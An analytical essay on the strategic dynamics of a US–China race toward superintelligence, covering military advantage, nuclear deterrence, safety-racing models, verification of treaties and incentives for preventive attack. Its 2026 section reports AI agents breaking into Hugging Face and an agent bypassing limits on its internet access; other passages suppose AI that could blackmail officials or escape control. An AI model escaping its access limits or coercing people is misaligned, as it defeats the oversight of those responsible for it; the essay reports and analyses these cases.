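Aschenbrenner compares the effect of a lead in superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, stealth and sensors. Superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, and that a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

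The Gulf War shows how much an army can gain from better weapons once it has them. By 1991 the coalition had already built its aircraft, tested its bombs and trained its crews. A country that has just used AI to design a better fighter would still have to build it, test it and train crews to fly it, and each step takes time.

The first military effects would probably be in cyber operations, because an AI that finds flaws in computer systems can run on existing chips and start work immediately. Pruet and colleagues call a system "spiky" if it has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. One side could therefore gain a large advantage in cyber operations before its AI was superhuman at most other things. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, considers it possible that superintelligence would quickly produce a "wonder weapon" that could get past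 an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems.

Even a successful cyberattack might not have a lasting effect, because engineers can restore a network, replace a computer or go back to radios and paper codes. To win anything permanent, the attacker would have to follow up with troops, missiles or a coup before the victim recovered. Cyberwar also makes commanders less sure that their own equipment will work, and Fearon suggests that if both sides have this doubt, each may be more reluctant to attack.

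AI might also help generals plan. Pruet and colleagues describe operations with traps, which are moves that look good at first and turn out badly only many decisions later. For example, an army might move its fuel to a port that seems safe and find three weeks later that the enemy has cut every road out of it. If only one side's AI can look far enough ahead to detect such traps, a small improvement in planning could give that side a sudden advantage. But the AI would still need good information about the enemy, who will be trying to mislead it.

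Production is slower. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and that factories could eventually make billions of drones. At 30 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. If two countries start at the same size and one begins this growth four months earlier, it would have only about 9 per cent more output, according to the lead formula. A short lead in AI would therefore produce a large lead in weapons only if factory output grew much faster, or if the leader found a way to keep pulling ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a temporary head start and an economic lead that reinforces itself.

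Research would also speed up unevenly. Forethought expects the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where AI can work mostly by reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains where researchers need slow or expensive experiments. Developing many weapons depends partly on such experiments. Even if an AI can design a missile in an afternoon, engineers may still need to fire it several times to find out why it breaks up.

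After an army buys new technology, it still has to put it to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. CNAS likewise argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would have to apply it to important tasks at a cost competitive with other methods, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that enemies adapt, which would limit the easy victories available even to a perfect intelligence.

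These steps make a lead of a few months much less significant in weapons than in AI. The main exception is cyber operations, where the leader could act before the follower's AI caught up. With a lead of several years, the delays would matter less, because the leader would have time to build what its AI had designed and train with it.

### Would the lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but the United States and China both have them. To achieve a decisive strategic advantage, either country would have to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

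Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could give a country military dominance, and he expects a lead of a couple of years to be enough. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Superintelligence might also invent other methods.

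Fearon disagrees. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists, he argues that a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it doesn't need to match the enemy's economy or technology. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks this would remain true even if the attacker had superintelligence, because there are so many ways to protect and deliver a bomb.

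Submarines are the hardest to attack. The leader would have to find and destroy all of them at nearly the same time. If a rival had four at sea and the leader had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one survived, assuming the attempts were independent, and a single submarine could destroy several cities.

A breakthrough in sensors could greatly improve those chances by revealing every submarine at once. Pruet and colleagues describe a world in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. The United States designs its new Columbia-class submarines to serve for decades, but detection technology could be far ahead of that design before the last one enters service. Sensors made with better superconductors, for example, might detect the slight magnetic disturbance from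 a submarine's metal hull. Researchers have begun to use AI to look for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Fearon thinks submarine forces could adapt. He repeats a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, where foreign anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. A country could also hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, apparently in part out of worry about American missile defences.

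Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they can move, hide and be disguised. An attacker with a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 40 launchers would have only about a 45 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender could make the task harder by adding hundreds of decoys, which the attacker would have to identify or hit as well. Fearon cites Edward Geist, the author of a book on AI and nuclear war, who argues that combining readings from many sensors to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer. If Geist is right, a more intelligent machine would not solve the problem. But his argument assumes that the defender creates enough confusion, and a careless defender might not.

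The leading state would also have to get everything right the first time. It could rehearse parts of the plan, but never the whole strike against a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably work out its chances when thousands of steps all had to succeed. A president told that a first strike has a 99 per cent chance of success would have no good way to check the figure.

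Missile defence against a nuclear attack also has to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped. That is an excellent result against conventional missiles, but at the same rate three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. If each interception had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 300 would be about 5 per cent.

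Thousands of interceptors could greatly improve those odds. If each interceptor had a 90 per cent chance of hitting, five aimed at the same missile would all miss only once in 100,000 times. But this calculation assumes that their failures are independent. A good decoy, or a missile that changes course unpredictably, could make all five miss for the same reason. Fearon also points out that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. An attacker could smuggle a small bomb into a city, or send one towards a port in an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

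The leading country might instead try to stop its enemy from ordering a launch. Armies already isolate parts of their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they could do this more thoroughly, with strong encryption and paper codes as a backup. A cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but he suspects a country facing such an AI would have bigger problems than its nuclear weapons.

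### Whether the defender could respond in time

The main strength of Fearon's case is that nearly all of his countermeasures are possible with existing technology or modest improvements to it. But they take time to put in place, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then quickly build what it needs for a first strike, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures fast enough.

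This argument works best for a lead of several years. A country four months behind would get the same cheap hardware four months later and could prepare in the meantime. Hiding weapons is also often cheaper than finding them. For example, an inflatable decoy launcher costs much less than a satellite network that can recognise it as a fake.

Secrecy could cancel some of these advantages. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders noticing. If so, a defender that could move its submarines in six weeks might not know it had a reason to. But the attacker would still have to build and place its sensors, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing a large enough network.

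On balance, Fearon has the stronger case when the lead is a few months and the defender's nuclear forces are varied and well hidden. Aschenbrenner's case becomes more plausible if the lead lasts for years or the defender has only a few weapons in known places. LawAI, a research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence remains the most important element of the AGI race. But none of them can rule out a technology that nobody has imagined. An argument that relies on such a technology is hard to test, because its supporters can answer any countermeasure by imagining a more capable AI.

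A country with a lead in AI could gain a great deal without defeating nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, or help another country to seize disputed land that its enemy wouldn't risk a nuclear war to keep. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Superior AI might let one side win every conventional battle, but the other could still respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

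The measures that keep a deterrent safe from AI could also make it more dangerous. Fearon says that a country worried that an enemy could take over its missiles could program them in advance and let them fly without further contact. An enemy would then have no connection to hack, but the country's own leaders could not recall missiles launched by mistake.

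## Why rivals might cut safety to stay ahead, and whether they could agree not to

A country that leads by a few months can use that time to test its AI or to get further ahead. If its rival is close behind and willing to skip tests, it may lose its lead by testing carefully. Both sides may then take risks that neither would take without a competitor.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

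A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap of Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can accept second place, in which case the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

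s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader therefore loses the race if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e. It wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can maintain complete safety.

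If complete safety takes ten months of work and the leader is two months ahead, the gap is 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend only two months on safety without being overtaken, because the runner-up is willing to spend none. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can spend four months, because the runner-up could overtake only by building an AI with an 80 per cent chance of disaster, which would leave it no better off than coming second.

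Armstrong and colleagues don't model takeoff speed, but a fast takeoff would probably raise enmity. In a slow race the loser can catch up, so a government that expects to match its rival's AI within two years might put the payoff from coming second at 0.8, which means an enmity of only 0.2. But if the winner of a fast takeoff gains a decisive strategic advantage, coming second could mean losing for good. Enmity would then approach 1, even if the two governments disliked each other no more than before, and a leader with the same two-month lead would cut its safety work from ten months to two.

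Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster in this model. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if everyone's is public. When capabilities are public, two teams that are nearly level know it and cut their precautions. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

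More competitors usually increase the risk. In the same example with public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent, because the best two of five are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

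The model treats all safety work as a delay, which is too pessimistic for military AI. An army wants a system that follows orders, so some of the work that makes the AI safer also makes it a better weapon. The army has much less reason to take precautions that mainly protect other people or guard against failures it considers unlikely.

### What players did in a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when people acted out such a race in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on, and it can keep these decisions secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change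 society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Players in the company roles spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into capability and rushed to add the missing safety work near the end.

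Agreements rarely helped. Negotiations late in the game usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both governments. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Players seldom prioritized auditing the laboratories.

Most of the players knew a good deal about AI, and many worked on it or were training to, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain their choices. The rules of the game might explain them, because teams win partly by reaching advanced AI and the game ends soon afterwards, which gives players little reason to hold back on the last turn. A real president would have much more to lose. The facilitators also helped design the game and decided whether players' actions succeeded. They wrote the study partly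 from memory, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

The games are weak evidence about what governments would do, but they show that understanding a risk isn't always enough to make people stop. The facilitators also concluded from them that an agreement needs to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. In the terms of Armstrong's model, such a guarantee lowers enmity by making second place less frightening. But nobody could force a country with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise.

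### The case for racing

People who want their country to race don't have to deny any of these dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they oppose as four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Another country is already racing or probably will.

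If all four are true, a country that holds back may not be much safer, because its rival will take the risks anyway. The country that holds back may also lose its independence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two arguments that racers often make. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so people would benefit from getting it sooner. The second is that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with the research, so a pause meant to allow time for safety methods might delay them.

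Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might choose it. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the world. If American leaders consider foreign domination as bad as human extinction, they should go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is better than a 20 per cent one. Humanity as a whole might prefer that they stop, since people can recover from domination but not from extinction, but a government that puts its own survival first would not share that view.

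The theory of offensive realism strengthens the case. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, its best-known proponent, argues that states have no higher authority to protect them and can't be sure what other states intend. Even a friendly government may be replaced by a hostile one. He concludes that states are safest when they are much stronger than all others, and that great powers try to reach that position unless it would require too great a sacrifice. Maurizio Tinnirello has applied the theory to AI and the pursuit of global hegemony.

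If offensive realism is right, proof that China had no superintelligence programme would not persuade American leaders to stop their own, and might even encourage them, since they would have a better chance of winning. The same would be true of Chinese leaders if the United States held back.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they support not racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that states care most about survival. The assumption about survival comes from defensive realism, which holds that states mainly want security rather than dominance.

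If superintelligence is that powerful, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Secrecy does not solve the problem. If the rival's spies can steal the research, the leader's advantage disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

If the same assumption holds, losing control of the AI would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army in the world would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would require extremely rapid improvement, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interrupt it. Rapid improvement would leave little time to test whether methods for controlling one generation of AI still worked on the next.

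If the AI does obey, the danger becomes a domestic political one. Whoever commands a system that can overpower China can probably use it to overpower Congress as well. A race also requires haste and secrecy, which make it harder for courts, legislators and the public to oversee the project. Americans who want to race to protect democracy could therefore win the race but lose their own democracy. Better control over the AI does not reduce this risk and might increase it.

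Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also undermines safety research. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays within the range of abilities it knows how to handle. Tests can warn the developer that its AI is about to leave this range, but the warning is useless if competition prevents the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI models. Safety research does need advanced AI, as advocates of racing argue, but researchers also need time to use it. New laws and treaties take time too, and faster computers do little to speed them up.

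These arguments are convincing if the dangers are large. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control would be, and a government that puts the chance at 1 per cent may decide the risk is worth taking. The arguments also depend on leaders understanding the danger to themselves. A president who expects to command the superintelligence may not mind that it concentrates power.

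### Would each side stop if the other did?

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look like a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather not race if the other doesn't, so they race only if they don't trust each other enough to hold back.

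The difference depends on whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
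| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Making a shared race more dangerous isn't enough to change that, because a country would still rather race alone than have both hold back. In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the last of their four versions is a true trust dilemma. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on cooperation bringing large benefits, such as shared safety research and greater trust between the two countries.

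Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. Yet the order alone can't tell a government how much it has to trust its rival. In a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is greater than:

(loss from holding back alone) ÷ (loss from holding back alone + gain from both holding back)

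Here the loss is how much worse a side does by holding back alone than if both race, and the gain is how much better it does if both hold back than by racing alone. With the numbers in the fourth row, the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so a one-in-three chance is enough. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a one-in-nine chance is enough. They argue on similar grounds that even verification that is far from perfect could make cooperation possible.

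This seems too optimistic. In their numbers, holding back alone is only slightly worse than a race, but the racers mainly fear that it would be a disaster. If the payoff for holding back alone, in the fourth row, were −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the two governments would need much better evidence about each other.

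Offensive realists would go further and dispute the ranking of outcomes. If permanent dominance is the best outcome, racing alone is better than any agreement, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. But a country gains dominance only if it survives the race. If dominance is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 6 and failure is worth nothing, racing alone makes sense only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

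A trust dilemma is probably the better description if leaders take the risks of war and loss of control seriously and mainly want to be secure. But a fast takeoff makes mistaken trust very dangerous, so that description gives less reason for hope than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

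These pauses show that competition doesn't always force a developer to keep going. But they followed actual incidents, which are harder to ignore than an estimate of future risk. A company that stops for two weeks can also expect to be in business afterwards, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought coming second would be permanent.

Anthropic's policy is closer to Armstrong's model, in which a developer's level of safety depends on its lead. In February the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

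Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. In a trust dilemma, one would expect rivals to be willing to match each other's restraint. But this was an easy test of that willingness, because accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. The White House accord that followed doesn't limit how fast companies can advance AI.

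The American and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is relatively easy to agree on, because neither government wants terrorists to have such models, whatever it plans to do with its own.

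By September the mood had worsened. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Washington had accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs and had threatened sanctions, while Beijing complained about chip controls. Meanwhile, former officials and researchers from both countries were holding unofficial, usually private talks, known as Track Two talks. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who took part in several over the summer, said people could speak more candidly there because they didn't have to reach a public consensus.

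In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that this agreement was possible only after years of quiet discussion. A fast takeoff might last less than a year, so most of the trust-building would have to happen before it began.

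Trump and Xi met again in late September, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The next round is due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) says negotiators had earlier discussed a system for reporting incidents serious enough to affect national security.

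In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

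None of these steps requires either country to make its AI less powerful. A warning channel could help both avoid accidents even if they keep competing as hard as they can, so agreeing to one doesn't show that either government would stop developing more powerful AI if the other did. The events of 2026 are consistent with leaders competing hard but not yet acting as though coming second would be permanent. If they come to believe it would be, their willingness to cooperate could change quickly.

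### What verification would have to detect

A treaty between rivals would have to specify what each side may not do and give each a way to check that the other complies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty could cover military AI in general, because military and civilian uses look much the same and both are spreading through the economy. They think a ban on superintelligence projects is more practical, since nobody depends on superintelligence yet and building it would probably require the largest data centres.

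A large secret data centre would be the easiest thing to detect. Satellites can photograph its construction, and intelligence agencies can track its electricity use, its chip purchases and the movements of well-known researchers. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, independent auditors and chips that help reveal how their owners use them, so that a cheat would have to evade several kinds of monitoring at once.

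Even when both sides know about a data centre, it is hard to know what happens inside it. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work and recognise the start of an intelligence explosion, which might not involve a giant training run at first. Thousands of copies of an existing model could be doing AI research on the same chips that were used to answer customers' questions the week before, and the two uses would look almost identical from outside the building. Inspectors would probably need records of what the chips were doing and a way to confirm that the records were genuine.

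Better algorithms would be even harder to detect, because a small team can develop them without a new building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such improvements could eventually let a country build very capable AI with computing resources that are harder to monitor. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore weaken each year, and the two sides would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also need to watch for stolen model weights, which could let a country skip much of the forbidden work.

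Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating can also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war. A country could reduce this problem by keeping its largest training computers away from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors never have to enter the military sites.

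Armstrong's model suggests another reason to limit what inspectors report. If the treaty collapsed, two governments that had learned they were nearly level would have more reason to cut safety. Ideally, an inspection would show only whether a country was within the agreed limit, not how capable its AI was. This is technically difficult because the easiest way to check whether a system is too powerful is to test what it can do.

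Verification would also have to be fast. If inspectors take four months to notice a violation, the cheater gains a four-month lead, which is small if AI ability doubles every year but large if it doubles every month. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough, but they also think that only extremely rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage. With progress that fast, inspectors would have very little time to catch a violation.

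The other country would then need time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a possible penalty, but sanctions often take years to do serious damage, and a government that expects to have superintelligence within months may be willing to endure them until then. A threat to sabotage the data centre would work faster, but with a much higher risk of war.

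## How a rival's takeoff could lead to sabotage or war

If two countries can't agree on limits they trust, the one falling behind may consider using force while it still has a chance of winning. War would hurt both, so in principle they should be able to find a peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting. A fast takeoff makes this harder, because the country pulling ahead can't convincingly promise to keep the deal once it is much stronger.

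### The commitment problem

Fearon described this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why rational governments ever fight. Suppose two countries claim an oil field worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side $20 billion. Each can therefore expect $30 billion from fighting, but would get $50 billion by splitting the field in half.

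Two countries may fight over oil they could share because each knows its own strength better than the other does and has a motive to exaggerate it. They may also fight because of a commitment problem. If one country will be far stronger in five years, nothing will make it keep a promise to go on sharing the oil, so its rival may prefer to fight now at even odds. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown. The rising country can make concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts quickly, nothing that country can give up today is worth as much as its rival expects to lose.

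A simplified case shows when an attack makes sense. Everything in dispute is worth 1 in total. A declining state has a chance p of winning a war now and a chance q of winning one after the shift in power. The harm it suffers from fighting is c. Its patience, d, is the weight it gives to the time after the shift, and it gives the time before the shift a weight of 1 − d.

Attacking now is worth p − c. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is everything in dispute until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After that, the rival has no reason to offer more than the state could get by fighting, which is q − c, or nothing if that is negative. The state therefore attacks if:

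p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q − c)

With p at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the results are:

| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (q) | Value of attacking now | Best value of waiting | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.325 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No |

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the chance of winning still fell from 50 to 5 per cent, but in nine equal steps, with the same patience at every step. At a war cost of 0.2, the rival could then always offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. A fast takeoff might instead cause the whole fall in a single step.

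The declining state may attack even if it isn't certain it will decline. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 5 per cent because of the rival's AI or stay the same, and it must decide whether to attack before it knows which. With a war cost of 0.2, it attacks if it puts the probability of the fall above about 26 per cent.

If the losses from war would be large enough, a state has no motive to attack. In this example, the threshold is 0.4, even if the state expects its chances to collapse. Most countries would lose far more than that in a nuclear war. But the losses are relative to what leaders think is at stake, and leaders who consider foreign domination almost as bad as destruction will be willing to accept greater losses to avoid it.

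### Could the leading country bind itself?

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney applies the commitment problem to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because international pressure would no longer work.

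Delaney raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI. The United States could design its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone from building an AI without the same rule. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. But such an AI would have to disobey its own government on the most important military question it might ever face, and Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to bind itself this way. China would also need a way to check that the rule was there and that no secret system lacked it. Perfect military obedience therefore makes the commitment problem worse, since an AI that does whatever its government wants can't reassure anyone who distrusts that government.

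The leading country might not use its advantage to dominate others. Delaney points out that by subduing China, the United States could lose trade and divert resources from its own rapid growth, and a few surviving nuclear weapons could still destroy American cities. These considerations give Chinese leaders reason to be less afraid, but they don't guarantee American restraint, and the next president might weigh them differently.

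### Would a nuclear power attack first?

States have started wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war for that reason, and cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack.

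The best-known attacks on weapons programmes were against countries that could not respond with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. These cases show that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would do the same to a nuclear power.

Rendall and colleagues still think that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion in the rival's laboratories were obvious. This fits the worked case. Today there is only weak evidence that a rival's AI will transform the balance of power, so the motive to attack is weak. The motive would be strongest once the takeoff had visibly begun, when there would be the least time for diplomacy.

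Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon's arguments that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence can prevent a war only if the frightened government believes them.

Mueller describes three ways to make an attack less tempting. A country can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival inducements, such as shared technology, to accept the status quo. The first two may clash with the third, because a country that moves its data centres into bunkers and threatens retaliation may convince its rival that it is preparing to dominate.

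### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this temptation to attack as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt and Wang, then head of Scale AI, had both pressed Washington to spend more on military AI to counter China. The three expected great powers to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a superintelligence. If every government knew this, none would have much to gain from trying to build one. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

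Under MAIM, a government would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile or drone strikes on data centres and power stations, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the other side a chance to stop. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers.

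The proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. As a prediction, Delaney divides it into three claims and gives his confidence in each, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China will respond with sabotage or attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
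- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates, which are one researcher's judgements, gives a 25 per cent chance that events follow the whole pattern. The same estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

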